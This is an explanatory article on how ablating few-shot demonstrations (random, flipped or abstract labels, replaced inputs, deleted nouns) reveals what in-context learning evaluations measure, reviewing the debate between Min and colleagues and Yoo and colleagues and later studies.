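# Ablating demonstrations to find out what a few-shot evaluation measures

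## What is a few-shot evaluation, and how can changing its examples test it?

A few-shot evaluation tests a language model with a prompt that contains a few solved examples followed by the question to answer. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The solved examples are called demonstrations, and each usually consists of an input, such as a film review, followed by its label, the answer for that input, such as "positive". The model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, don't change, so the demonstrations affect the model only by being in the prompt. Researchers call this effect in-context learning, though they disagree about how much learning it involves. One way to find out is to run an ablation, in which the researcher removes or corrupts one part of the demonstrations, keeps the rest fixed and measures the change in the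 score.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, established the method with GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 175 billion parameters. Their zero-shot prompts contained only a plain-language instruction. One-shot prompts added one demonstration, and few-shot prompts added as many as would fit, a number called k that was typically 10 to 100. For each test item, they drew the k demonstrations at random, usually from the task's training set. Where a separate development set existed, they tried a few values of k on it and used the best one for the test, so the k used for a published score may have been tuned.

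Few-shot evaluation is still used, especially for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation set-ups on 26 small base models in four languages. It judged each set-up by whether its scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Five demonstrations worked better than none in 70% of the comparisons. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used from 0 to 32 demonstrations with models that take images as well as text.

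The zero-shot baseline is the score on the same items with no demonstrations, and the few-shot gain is the score with correct demonstrations minus that baseline. Both need reading against chance level, the score that random guessing would earn: 50% with two equally common labels, 25% with four. To put tasks with different chance levels on one scale, evaluators often rescale a score s with chance level b, both between 0 and 1:

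rescaled score = max(0, (s − b) / (1 − b))

An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.5 on a two-label task and about 0.67 on a four-label one. The formula sets every score below chance to zero. This discards useful information in ablation studies, because a model that has learned a reversed rule from its demonstrations will score below chance.

Demonstrations can also lower a model's score. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, a single demonstration sharply lowered Phi-4's score, and the model's predictions collapsed into a single class.

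### How the answers are scored

In free generation, the model writes a reply and a program extracts the answer, usually by searching for a fixed pattern. The program then compares it with the correct answer, called the gold label. If the pattern expects "positive" and the model writes "a rave review", the program marks the item wrong. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that without the extraction code and the raw outputs, it is difficult to separate whether a model followed the format from whether it answered correctly. Demonstrations show the expected form, so under free generation they can raise a model's score even if it judges reviews no better than before.

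The alternative is to compare label probabilities. The evaluator appends each allowed label to the prompt in turn and computes its probability. For a label y made up of the tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁ to tₘ, after the input x, this is

log P(y | x) = log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₘ | x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The label with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Each extra token can only lower the total, which favours short labels, so evaluators often divide the total by the label's length. Another correction subtracts the label's log-probability after a neutral text such as "Answer:", to offset the model's preference for words that are likely regardless of the question.

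Under this method, the model cannot give an answer outside the label space, which is the set of answers the task allows. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 2%, "negative" 1%, and other words the remaining 97%. The answer counts as "positive", although free generation would probably have produced neither label. Many commercial services do not expose the probabilities, so evaluators can only use free generation with those services' models.

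The score also depends on which strings the evaluator compares. In a cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the candidates are the full answer texts. In a multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the candidates are the letters. Biderman and colleagues report that the model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in a multiple-choice format on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions. The multiple-choice score is about chance.

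Probabilities can be compared in either direction. The direct method picks the label with the highest probability after the input, argmax over y of P(y | x). With demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) in the prompt, it becomes

argmax over y of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, proposed the channel method, which scores the input after each label. Bayes' rule gives P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x). The term P(x) is the same for every label, and so is P(y) on the assumption that all labels are equally likely beforehand. Both drop out, which leaves argmax over y of P(x | y). In the demonstrations, too, each label now comes before its input:

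argmax over y of P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y)

For the review "A three-hour cinema master class", the direct method compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" after the review. The channel method compares the probability of the review after each phrase.

Whether demonstrations help or hurt can depend on the method. On a set of film reviews, adding 16 demonstrations lowered the score of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 63.0% to 58.9% with the direct method but raised it from 77.1% to 85.0% with the channel method. Ablating the labels may also affect the two methods differently, because a direct model has to predict the label, while a channel model only conditions on it.

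### What a demonstration can supply

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, distinguish four things that a model might take from demonstrations:

- The input-label mapping is the rule that links inputs to their correct labels: praise goes with "positive", complaint with "negative".
- The kind of input, which they call the distribution of the input text, is the sort of text the task deals in, here short remarks about films.
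- The label space is the pair of words "positive" and "negative", whichever review each one follows.
- The format, in their narrow sense, is the pairing of an input with a label. Other authors use the word more broadly, for layout and the form of the answer.

A set of demonstrations may supply only part of one of these. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) studies why scientific papers cite one another, and one of its datasets has six labels. A prompt with three demonstrations shows three of those labels and omits the most common one.

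Correct demonstrations supply all four components, and a bare zero-shot prompt supplies none. Write S(m, i, l, f) for the score, with a 1 for each component present (mapping, inputs, label space, format) and a 0 for each one absent. The few-shot gain is then S(1,1,1,1) − S(0,0,0,0), and any of the four components could contribute to it. An ablation of the mapping measures S(1,1,1,1) − S(0,1,1,1), the drop in score when only the mapping is removed. The drops from removing each component separately need not add up to the gain. For example, if the label space and the kind of input are each enough to reveal that the task is about sentiment, removing either one may not lower the score, while removing both lowers it a lot. The gain also depends on the baseline prompt, since an instruction such as "answer positive or negative" supplies the label space before any demonstration does.

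GPT-3's results show that few-shot gains can have different explanations. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4% few-shot. Brown and colleagues attributed the rise to the format, because a standard language model has no indication that the passage should end after exactly one word until the examples make this clear. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the score rose from 14.4% to 41.5%, and they suggested that the questions or the style of their answers were unlike GPT-3's training text. Neither explanation requires the model to have learned a new rule from the examples, though the scores don't rule that out. Brown and colleagues left open whether models learn new tasks from a prompt or recognise patterns from training. The usual terms for these possibilities are task learning and task recognition, which Mao,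 Liu and colleagues (2024) discuss in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*.

Two older controls also remove what a score supposedly depends on. The first concerns natural language inference, which asks whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) withheld the premise and trained a model on the hypothesis alone. On six of ten datasets, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common label, so word choice and grammar in the hypotheses revealed some of the answers. The second control concerns probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a larger model's internal activations. A probe may succeed by memorising that "walk" is a verb. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang therefore also trained the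 probe on a control task, in which each distinct word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This control assumes that only the probe, and not the activations, can account for success on random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned that assumption after a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on such a task.

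### One prompt and its variants

The following prompt has four demonstrations and one item to answer, for which the gold label is "positive":

```
A warm, funny film. → positive
The plot makes no sense. → negative
I would gladly see it again. → positive
Two hours wasted. → negative
The cast is superb. →
```

It contains no instruction and no field names such as "Review" or "Sentiment", because those words would hint at the task in every variant. Five versions differ only in their labels:

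| Review | Gold | Random | Flipped | Abstract | One label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | positive | positive | negative | K | negative |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative | positive | positive | M | negative |
| I would gladly see it again. | positive | negative | negative | K | negative |
| Two hours wasted. | negative | negative | positive | M | negative |

Three more change what stands beside the label, or leave out one side of the pair:

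| Inputs only | Labels only | Unrelated sentences, real labels |
|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | positive | The ferry leaves at nine. → negative |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative | Store the paint somewhere dry. → positive |
| I would gladly see it again. | positive | The council met on Tuesday. → positive |
| Two hours wasted. | negative | Oak burns more slowly than pine. → negative |

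The variants keep and remove the four components as follows:

| Variant | Mapping | Kind of input | Label space | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Random labels | removed | kept | kept | kept |
| Flipped labels | reversed | kept | kept | kept |
| Abstract labels | kept, in new symbols | kept | replaced | kept |
| One label throughout | removed | kept | reduced to one label | kept |
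| Inputs only | removed | kept | removed | removed |
| Labels only | removed | removed | kept | removed |
| Unrelated sentences, real labels | removed | removed | kept | kept |

Random labels isolate the effect of the mapping, and Min and colleagues found that they lowered most models' scores by no more than five points. However, random labels remove the mapping only on average. With two possible labels, each random label has an even chance of being correct. Two of the four are correct here, and one draw in sixteen reproduces the gold prompt exactly. Min and colleagues drew each label with equal probability, which can change how often each label appears. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), a study of models that take audio, instead shuffled the existing labels among the examples, which preserves the proportions.

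Flipping the labels replaces the true rule with a false one. A model that follows the demonstrations will answer "negative" to "The cast is superb", while a model that relies on its prior, the tendency it learned in training, will still answer "positive". With three or more labels, the researcher has to replace each label with the same wrong one every time, because inconsistent wrong labels don't form a rule.

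Abstract labels keep a rule that the model could learn but remove the help that the words "positive" and "negative" give. The evaluator now compares the probabilities of K and M, and the relevant baseline is chance, because without demonstrations nothing connects K with praise. Min and colleagues also replace the labels, using random English words, but they assign these words to inputs at random, so there is no rule to learn.

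Giving every example the same label also removes the mapping between inputs and labels, but it hides the fact that a second answer exists. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight descriptions of cats and dogs, all with the same label, and tested them on the animal that the label did not name. Accuracy was 12% or lower in every model, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Liu scored only those items because a model that always repeats the label it has seen gets every item right in the class that label names, so it would score 50% on an equal mix of both classes, the same as guessing.

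The variants without pairs are harder to interpret on their own because each removes three components at once, so Min and colleagues matched them with variants that restore only the pairing. They compared inputs alone with the same inputs followed by random English words. Neither version shows the real labels or a usable rule, so a difference in score suggests that the format matters. They compared labels alone with unrelated sentences followed by randomly chosen real labels, taking the sentences from a news corpus and keeping them close to the test input in length.

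## Do scores fall when the example labels are random?

If a model learns its task from the demonstrations, giving them random labels should remove the rule it needs and lower its score towards the zero-shot baseline. Min and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found that scores fell by only a few points. A reply published the same year used a slightly different set-up and reported much larger falls. Neither study tested a model larger than GPT-3.

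### Gold labels against random labels

Min and colleagues tested six language models. The smallest were GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and MetaICL, a copy of GPT-2 Large trained further on many labelled datasets laid out as few-shot prompts. The others were GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, two models from the fairseq family, with 6.7 billion and 13 billion, and GPT-3. The team ran each model with both the direct and the channel method and counted the combinations as 12 models.

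Of the 26 datasets, 16 were classification tasks, such as sentiment, paraphrase and hate-speech detection. The other 10 were multiple-choice tasks, in which the "label" is one of the answer options. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data, with a different set for each of five random seeds. Because of the budget, GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model were tested on only six datasets with three seeds. The published scores are averaged over seeds for each dataset and then over datasets, so every dataset counts equally.

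The metric for multiple choice was accuracy. For classification it was macro-F1, which suits datasets where some labels are much more common than others. The F1 score for one label is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where precision P is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of the items with that gold label that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all labels. A model that always gives the most common label scores zero on every other label, so its macro-F1 is low even if its accuracy is high.

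Demonstrations with gold labels mostly beat the zero-shot baseline by a clear margin. Replacing the gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL's scores fell the least, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suggested that its extra training had made it more likely to ignore the mapping from inputs to labels and use simpler features of the prompt.

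The result held across different numbers of demonstrations. Random labels lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points, except in classification with four demonstrations, where the drop was 4.4 points. Beyond eight demonstrations, scores rose little with either correct or random labels. In ordinary supervised training, additional labelled examples help a great deal when there are few of them, so this plateau also suggested that the models were learning little from the mapping between inputs and labels. Hand-written prompt layouts gave the same pattern as minimal ones.

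They also ran a harsher test on nine of the datasets, lowering the share of correct labels in steps from 100% to 0%. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of its few-shot gain in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, where it still scored above its zero-shot baseline. Three of the five classification datasets in this test had two labels, so making every label wrong meant swapping them. The other two had three labels, and the procedure picked a wrong one at random for each example, so the prompt showed no consistent rule.

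Some datasets were exceptions to the averages. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of sentences about company finances, labeled "positive", "neutral" or "negative", and scores also dropped clearly on a few hate-speech datasets. In other cases, the models gained little from gold demonstrations, so there was little to lose. With the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model did not do significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. The larger fairseq model, with the channel method, did better in classification without demonstrations than with gold ones.

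When Min and colleagues drew random labels in proportion to their frequency in the training data, rather than with equal probability, GPT-J's average drop in classification score with the channel method shrank from 5.0 to 3.5 points. Keeping the frequencies may have helped the model, but proportional draws are also correct more often. If 80% of items have one label and 20% the other, a proportional draw matches the gold label 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, against 50% for an equal draw.

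### Did the models learn from the demonstrations?

Min and colleagues concluded that language models do not learn new tasks at test time, if learning means capturing the input-label mapping in the demonstrations. They added that a model may ignore the task in the prompt and use its prior instead. Under a broader definition, learning also includes adapting to the kind of input, the labels and the format, provided that the predictions improve. The models did learn in this sense, because demonstrations with random labels still raised their scores. After further ablations, Min and colleagues attributed most of the gain to the kind of input, the labels and the format.

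The result meant that an evaluator could get close to the few-shot score without labelled data, by pairing unlabelled inputs with random labels, so the models could do more without labelled data than the usual zero-shot baseline suggested. It also meant that demonstrations might not help on a task whose mapping the model had not already learned in training.

The experiment does not fully support the narrow conclusion. The datasets were established language tasks, and most of the classification labels were meaningful words. If a model can already tell praise from complaint, a good score with random labels shows that it did not need the prompt's mapping from inputs to labels, but it might still have been able to use one.

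A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, which draws on these experiments, describes in-context learning as locating a concept that the model acquired in training. On this account the inputs, the labels, the format and the mapping can all provide evidence about which concept the prompt calls for. A simplified version with only two candidate rules shows how a model could use the mapping and still score well with random labels. Let O be the odds, before any demonstrations, in favour of the ordinary rule (praise goes with "positive") over the reversed one. Each correct demonstration multiplies the odds by some factor r greater than 1, and each wrong one divides them by r. After c correct and w wrong demonstrations, the odds are

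O × r^(c − w)

Suppose the odds favoring the ordinary rule over the reversed one start at O = 20, and each label multiplies or divides them by r = 1.5. Sixteen gold labels raise the odds further. Sixteen random labels on a two-label task are, on average, eight correct and eight wrong, which leaves the odds at 20. The model gives the same answer in both cases, so its accuracy is the same, since accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. Sixteen wrong labels divide the odds by 1.5¹⁶, or about 657, which puts the reversed rule ahead. If r were only 1.1, the same labels would divide the odds by about 4.6, and the ordinary rule would stay ahead.

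In this sketch, wrong labels can sometimes distinguish a model that ignores the mapping from inputs to labels from one that weighs it against a strong prior, but random labels can't. So MetaICL's high score with every label wrong is better evidence that it ignored the mapping than its small loss with random labels is. GPT-J's loss of nearly 10 points in classification suggests that it used the mapping to some extent.

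### How much do averages and settings hide?

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets hides those on which random labels have a strong effect, and that equally valid settings give a different result. They tested GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, 15 of which were also in the original study, and again used 16 demonstrations and five seeds. Their main results used the direct method and measured accuracy, and they did not correct label probabilities for length.

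Such choices made a large difference on the financial sentences. GPT-J's drop of nearly 14 points was in macro-F1 with the channel method. With the direct method, Yoo and colleagues recorded a drop from 55.1 to 19.1 in macro-F1, and from 71% to 20% in accuracy. The model, dataset and number of demonstrations were the same, but small differences in prompt layout and length correction may have contributed to the larger drop.

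The choice of model can matter as much. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, random labels lowered GPT-NeoX's accuracy from 88.3% to 84.9%, which fits the original finding. GPT-J's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 53.6%, close to the chance level of 50%. With every label wrong, GPT-J scored 49.4%, whereas a model that had adopted the reversed rule would have scored far below chance. GPT-J's macro-F1 of 33.7 was close to that of a model that gives every item the same answer. Contradictory or wrong labels can therefore disrupt a model's predictions without making it follow the opposite rule, a possibility that the two-rule sketch leaves out.

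Yoo and colleagues also found that the channel method weakened the effect of correct labels on average, as did correcting for the model's general preference for certain words and spelling out the task in the prompt, for example by asking whether a review is positive or negative. The effect grew with more demonstrations and, up to about 6 billion parameters, with model size. Label errors are therefore likely to matter less in an evaluation that uses the channel method and a detailed instruction than in one that uses the direct method and a bare prompt.

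### Measuring sensitivity to wrong labels

To replace impressions from a chart with a number, Yoo and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores at different shares of correct labels:

y = β₀ + β₁s

Here y is the score and s is the share of correct labels, both between 0 and 1. The slope β₁, called the label-correctness sensitivity, was 0.309 for GPT-J and 0.300 for GPT-NeoX over all 17 datasets. A slope of 0.3 means that accuracy falls by about 15 points when the share of correct labels drops from 100% to 50%, which is roughly the share that random labels get right on a two-label task. That drop is three times the upper end of the original study's range of 0 to 5 points.

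Individual datasets ranged from slightly negative slopes, where wrong labels improved the score, to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. The line can also misrepresent the path between its ends. GPT-NeoX's accuracy on the financial sentences went as follows:

| Share of correct labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.0% | 37.6% | 42.4% | 79.5% | 80.2% |

The score fell by less than one point when the first quarter of the labels was made wrong, and by another 37 when the second quarter was. A line through these data points has a slope of about 0.61, which implies a loss of 15 points for each quarter. Corrupting only a few labels would therefore have made this model look robust on this dataset, even though its score drops sharply once half the labels are wrong.

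A low slope may mean only that the model cannot do the task. Yoo and colleagues found that slopes below 0.1 came from datasets on which the models did poorly even with gold labels. In one of these datasets, the task is to decide whether two medical questions mean the same thing. GPT-J scored 50.9% with gold labels and 50.4% with random ones, about chance in both cases. Datasets like this reduce the average drop but don't show what a competent model takes from its demonstrations. The average drops in the original study have the same weakness, since several of its models were near chance on many datasets.

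A steep slope needs checking too. On the hate-speech dataset with the slope of 0.815, GPT-J barely separated hateful posts from harmless ones, even with correct demonstrations. Its macro-F1 with gold labels was 47.9, while always giving the most common label, which about 89% of the test items have, would score 47.2. Yet its accuracy averaged 80.5% with gold labels and 14.0% with every label wrong, which looks like strong dependence on the mapping.

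GPT-J's accuracy probably changed because the frequency of each label in the prompt changed. Most demonstrations carried the common label when the labels were gold, but a different one when every label was wrong. A model that copies the most frequent label in the prompt would then get most test items wrong. Yoo and colleagues also tested shuffling the gold labels among the demonstrations, which keeps their frequencies the same. GPT-J scored 87.7% with the shuffled labels, higher than with gold ones.

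They recognised this confound and repeated the test on unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of demonstrations for each label. The average slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so label frequency explains only part of the sensitivity on these datasets.

### What share of the gain depends on correct labels?

A slope does not show whether a loss is large compared with what the demonstrations had contributed. For that purpose, Yoo and colleagues defined the ground-truth label effect ratio:

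ratio = (gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot)

The ratio divides the part of the few-shot gain that disappears with random labels by the whole gain. Suppose a model scores 80 with gold labels and 76 with random ones. If its zero-shot score is 60, the ratio is 4/20 = 0.2, and correct labels seem to account for a fifth of the gain. If its zero-shot score is 75, the ratio is 4/5 = 0.8, and they seem to account for most of it. Random labels lower the score by 4 points in both cases, and only the zero-shot score differs. A clearer instruction in the zero-shot prompt could raise that score without changing how the model uses labels.

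The smaller the few-shot gain, the less stable the ratio. With a zero-shot score of 79, the same 4 points give a ratio of 4. Yoo and colleagues clipped the ratio, setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Clipping keeps extreme values from dominating an average, but it also merges different outcomes. The following ratios come from their published accuracies:

| Model and dataset | Zero-shot | Gold | Random | Ratio | After clipping |
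|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, film reviews (SST-2) | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-J, film reviews (SST-2) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| GPT-J, paraphrases (MRPC) | 68.4 | 59.7 | 43.5 | −1.9 | 0 |
| GPT-NeoX, pronoun reference (WNLI) | 56.3 | 44.8 | 51.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On film reviews, random labels left GPT-J 22 points below its zero-shot baseline, but the ratio is clipped to 1, as if they had only cancelled the gain. On paraphrases, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by 16 points, but the ratio is clipped to zero because even gold demonstrations had lowered the score. On the pronoun task, GPT-NeoX scored best with no demonstrations and worse with gold labels than with random ones, so its plausible-looking ratio of 0.6 comes from dividing one negative number by another. The ratio has its intended meaning only when gold demonstrations clearly beat the zero-shot baseline,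 so a report should also give the zero-shot, gold-label and random-label scores.

Label frequency can distort the ratio even when the gain is large. On a dataset of comments about race, GPT-J scored 32.2% zero-shot, 78.2% with gold labels and 55.2% with random labels, which gives a ratio of 0.5. With shuffled gold labels it again scored 78.2%, which lowers the ratio to 0. Its macro-F1 was 43.9 with both gold and shuffled labels, the same score a model gets on this dataset by always giving the most common label. The demonstrations had shown GPT-J which label was common, so the ratio of 0.5 reflected label frequency rather than correct labelling.

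The original study reported the share of the gain kept rather than lost, which was 92% for MetaICL. This share is the gain with all-wrong labels divided by the gain with gold labels, so it also depends on the zero-shot baseline.

### What survives of each claim

The 2022 experiments show that a few-shot gain alone is poor evidence that a model learned the input-label mapping from its demonstrations. On familiar tasks with meaningful labels, several models kept most of their gain when the demonstrations were labeled at random, and MetaICL kept most of its gain when the labels were wrong. GPT-J's results on film reviews and financial sentences contradict the broader claim that correct labels barely matter. Min and colleagues acknowledged in their limitations section that results may differ between datasets, and cited the reply's finding that wrong labels substantially lower classification scores.

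The reply's central objection also holds, because the average hid large differences between datasets and models. Its estimates of the effect's size are less certain, because the slope of about 0.3 comes from one scoring method and a bare prompt layout. The data behind it also include unbalanced datasets on which accuracy partly reflects label frequency.

Later work supports the view that correct labels often matter. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven newer models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on the 16 classification datasets from the original study. They varied the share of correct labels and used between 4 and 32 demonstrations. Scores changed considerably with the share of correct labels, and they describe this as contradicting the 2022 result. Adding demonstrations lowered scores when at most a quarter of the labels were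 correct, but helped five of the seven models when three quarters were correct. The other two had gained little even from gold labels. The comparison used the direct method, judging each answer by its first token, so it does not test whether the channel method would still give small drops.

The effect can be larger still when the model has to infer the rule from the prompt. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) corrupted a single demonstration in rule-inference tasks and left the others correct. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average, and by as much as 58 points on a task called Operator Induction. In these tasks the examples may be the model's only source for the rule, whereas a mislabeled film review contradicts something the model learned in training.

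Prior knowledge and demonstrations can also contribute to the same answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters perform few-shot sentence classification. Certain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, match the new item's class with the demonstrations and copy the corresponding labels. When the labels are meaningful words, heads of the same types carry the part of the model's preference that follows the demonstrations, while the part that follows word meaning lies outside this circuit. Random labels disrupt the evidence that these heads copy but leave the meaning of the words intact. This may be why a model that uses the mapping from inputs to labels can still score well when the labels are random.

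## What do unlabelled inputs, bare labels and unrelated text contribute?

A prompt with random labels still contains film reviews, the words "positive" and "negative", and a label after every review. Min and colleagues removed these features one at a time to find out which kept scores up. They tested MetaICL and GPT-J, each with the direct and the channel method, on five classification and four multiple-choice datasets.

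### Replacing the inputs or the label words

To test whether the kind of input matters, they replaced the task's inputs with sentences from a news corpus and paired each with a random label from the task's own set. In a prompt about company finances, one sentence described a colour-printed lithograph and was labelled "neutral". The fair comparison is with the task's own inputs under random labels, because only the inputs differ. The news sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points for GPT-J with the direct and channel methods, and for MetaICL with the channel method. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J with the direct method did significantly worse than with no demonstrations. Scores for MetaICL with the direct method hardly changed.

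Min and colleagues think that example inputs from the same kind of text as the test input make the task more like a language model's training, where a passage and the text before it usually belong together. A prompt that moves from news to a film review breaks that pattern.

To test the label space, the researchers kept the task's inputs but replaced its labels with the same number of random English words, drawn from a list of 61,569. Reports on company finances were followed by words such as "unanimity" and "wave". The direct models scored 5 to 16 points lower with these words than with random real labels. The channel models lost 0 to 2 points and sometimes gained. A channel model is given the labels and doesn't have to produce them, so knowing which labels exist helps it less. The direct models lost points even on multiple-choice tasks, which have no fixed label set. Perhaps the options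 in one dataset still resemble each other, as "bolts" and "screws" do in a set of science questions.

The direct models' drop in performance may overstate what the real label words contribute. The test answer still has to be one of the real labels, so the random words both hide the correct label space and show a wrong one. A model that predicts "wave" or "unanimity" after each report then has to choose between "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The experiment can't separate the effect of missing information from that of misleading information. News sentences have the same weakness, because they suggest a topic of their own.

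### Taking away one side of the pair

When the prompt contained only inputs or only labels, scores were close to the zero-shot baseline or below it. Min and colleagues concluded that pairing inputs with labels matters because it leads the model to follow the test input with a label too. After four unlabelled film reviews and a fifth as the test item, the natural continuation is a sixth review. The evaluator still compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" at that point, so a low score doesn't show that the model got no useful information from the reviews.

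Adding meaningless material to restore the pairs brought back most of the few-shot gain in several cases:

| Model and method | Demonstrations | Gain kept, classification | Gain kept, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaICL, direct | News sentences, random real labels | 95% | 82% |
| MetaICL, channel | Task inputs, random English words | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-J, channel | Task inputs, random English words | 87% | 75% |

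In all six cases, leaving out the meaningless half gave significantly worse scores.

The 95% figure comes from one small model under one scoring method, and there is good reason not to expect it elsewhere. Min and colleagues suggest that MetaICL's extra training on few-shot prompts taught it to rely on simple features such as layout. They also think that a model learns more readily from the kind of text it has to produce than from the kind it only reads. MetaICL's results fit this explanation. The news sentences hardly affected it with the direct method, in which it produces labels, and the random words hardly affected it with the channel method, in which it produces inputs. GPT-J had no such training, and news sentences clearly hurt its performance with the direct method too.

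Pairing inputs with labels is not enough either. In another variant, every demonstration repeated the test item itself, each time with a random label. The prompt had suitable inputs, real labels and the right format, but models scored significantly worse with it than with most other variants. Min and colleagues suspect that a sentence repeated so often looks like a separator between examples. The prompt also gives contradictory answers to the test question, which could lower the score by itself. When a model has to learn the rule from the demonstrations, it also matters which input goes with which label. *Watch and Learn* (2026) found that two ways of shuffling image–label pairs hurt vision-language models about equally.

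### Do newer models need relevant inputs?

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) repeated the input replacement on film-review sentences with 15 newer models. They swapped some or all of the reviews in 32-demonstration prompts for neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." When they replaced all 32, ten of the models' scores changed by half a point or less.

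Those ten models had already scored at least 99% with no demonstrations, so they had almost no gain from demonstrations to lose, and their results are weak evidence for the apparent reversal of the 2022 result. Every demonstration and test item also included an instruction to do sentiment analysis and output only "positive" or "negative", which told the models the task and the label space. The other five models' results are more informative. For the last column, the team edited the reviews to reverse their meaning, usually with a negation, and changed the labels to match.

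| Model | Zero-shot | Original reviews | 24 of 32 replaced by facts | All replaced by facts | All reversed, labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 85.6 | 56.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 97.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 97.5 | 95.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 92.1 |

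Three of the five models fell below their zero-shot baseline when the demonstrations contained no reviews. Llama-2 7B stayed at 99.1% with eight real reviews, so a model may need only a few relevant inputs. Qwen2.5 3B had the largest gain, 6.8 points, and kept 4.9 points of that gain with no reviews in its demonstrations.

The reversed reviews hurt performance more than the irrelevant facts in four of the five models, although they were still about films and had correct labels. A typical edit changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to begin "I can't say", with the label "negative". Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of such sentences leads the model to infer that negation is part of the task and then apply it to plain reviews. The largest of the newest models, Gemma-4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, were hardly affected and scored 99.9% and 99.4%. For the smaller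 models, inputs on the same topic as the test items evidently aren't enough.

Irrelevant text can change a model's answers even when its overall score stays the same. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added random tokens, web pages or made-up words to multiple-choice questions for GPT-5.4. Individual answers changed in ways that weren't visible in the overall accuracy, and the different kinds of text affected some of the same questions.

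### Deleting the nouns

A milder ablation removes some of the inputs' content but keeps them on topic. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave two base models, OLMo 3 7B and 32B, five demonstrations with or without their nouns. Without its noun, "A warm, funny film" would become "A warm, funny". The labels stayed correct, and each test item came with an instruction listing the possible answers.

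They tested the models on MNLI and RTE, two datasets for natural language inference, on the three rounds of ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool strong models, and on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. With two models, that makes twelve comparisons. The table shows the six in which intact demonstrations raised accuracy by at least two points:

| Model and dataset | No demonstrations | Intact | Nouns deleted |
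|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ANLI round 1 | 63.0 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| 7B, ANLI round 3 | 47.5 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| 7B, QNLI | 82.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| 32B, ANLI round 2 | 61.1 | 64.4 | 62.8 |
| 32B, ANLI round 3 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| 32B, QNLI | 88.5 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

In four of the six, the damaged demonstrations kept more than three quarters of the gain. In the other two, they kept about half and about a fifth.

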